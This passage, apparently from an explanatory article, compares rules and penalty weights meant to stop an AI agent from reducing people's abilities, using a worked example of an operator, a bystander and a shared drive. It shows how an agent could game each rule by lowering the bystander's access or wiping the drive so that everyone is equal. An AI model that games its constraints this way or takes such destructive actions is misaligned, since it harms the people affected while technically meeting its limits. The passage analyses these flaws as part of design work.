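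Heitzig and Potham mention two versions of such a rule for their long-term measure. The agent could be required to keep the measure from ever decreasing, or only from falling below its starting value. Applied to P in the example, the two versions differ once the operator has learned the skill and P has risen to 1.79 (with ξ at 2). If P must never decrease, the agent can't take away any of the operator's new ability, even if the operator starts to abuse it, unless someone else gains enough to make up for the loss. If P only has to stay at or above its starting value of 1, the agent can take the ability away. It can also leave the operator at 1 and push the bystander down to 0.35, because the operator's earlier gain offsets the bystander's later loss.

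A designer could replace the hard limits with penalties, so that an important enough task could justify some loss. Alamdari and colleagues describe such a weight as a budget for how much negative reward the agent will accept so that others can still do what they need to. With a weight of 4 on people's losses, for example, the bystander's loss of 0.25 would reduce the agent's reward by 1 unit. The agent would take the rooms from the bystander only if every other way of doing the task earned over 1 unit less. Penalties avoid blocking every useful action that sets someone back slightly, but an operator who can set the task reward can make it high enough to outweigh the bystander's loss of access.

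None of these combinations penalises the widening gap between the operator who learns a skill and the bystander who doesn't. A limit on the gap would penalise it, but would also forbid teaching one person at a time. The agent could also satisfy the limit by wiping the drive, which leaves everyone equal at 0.25.
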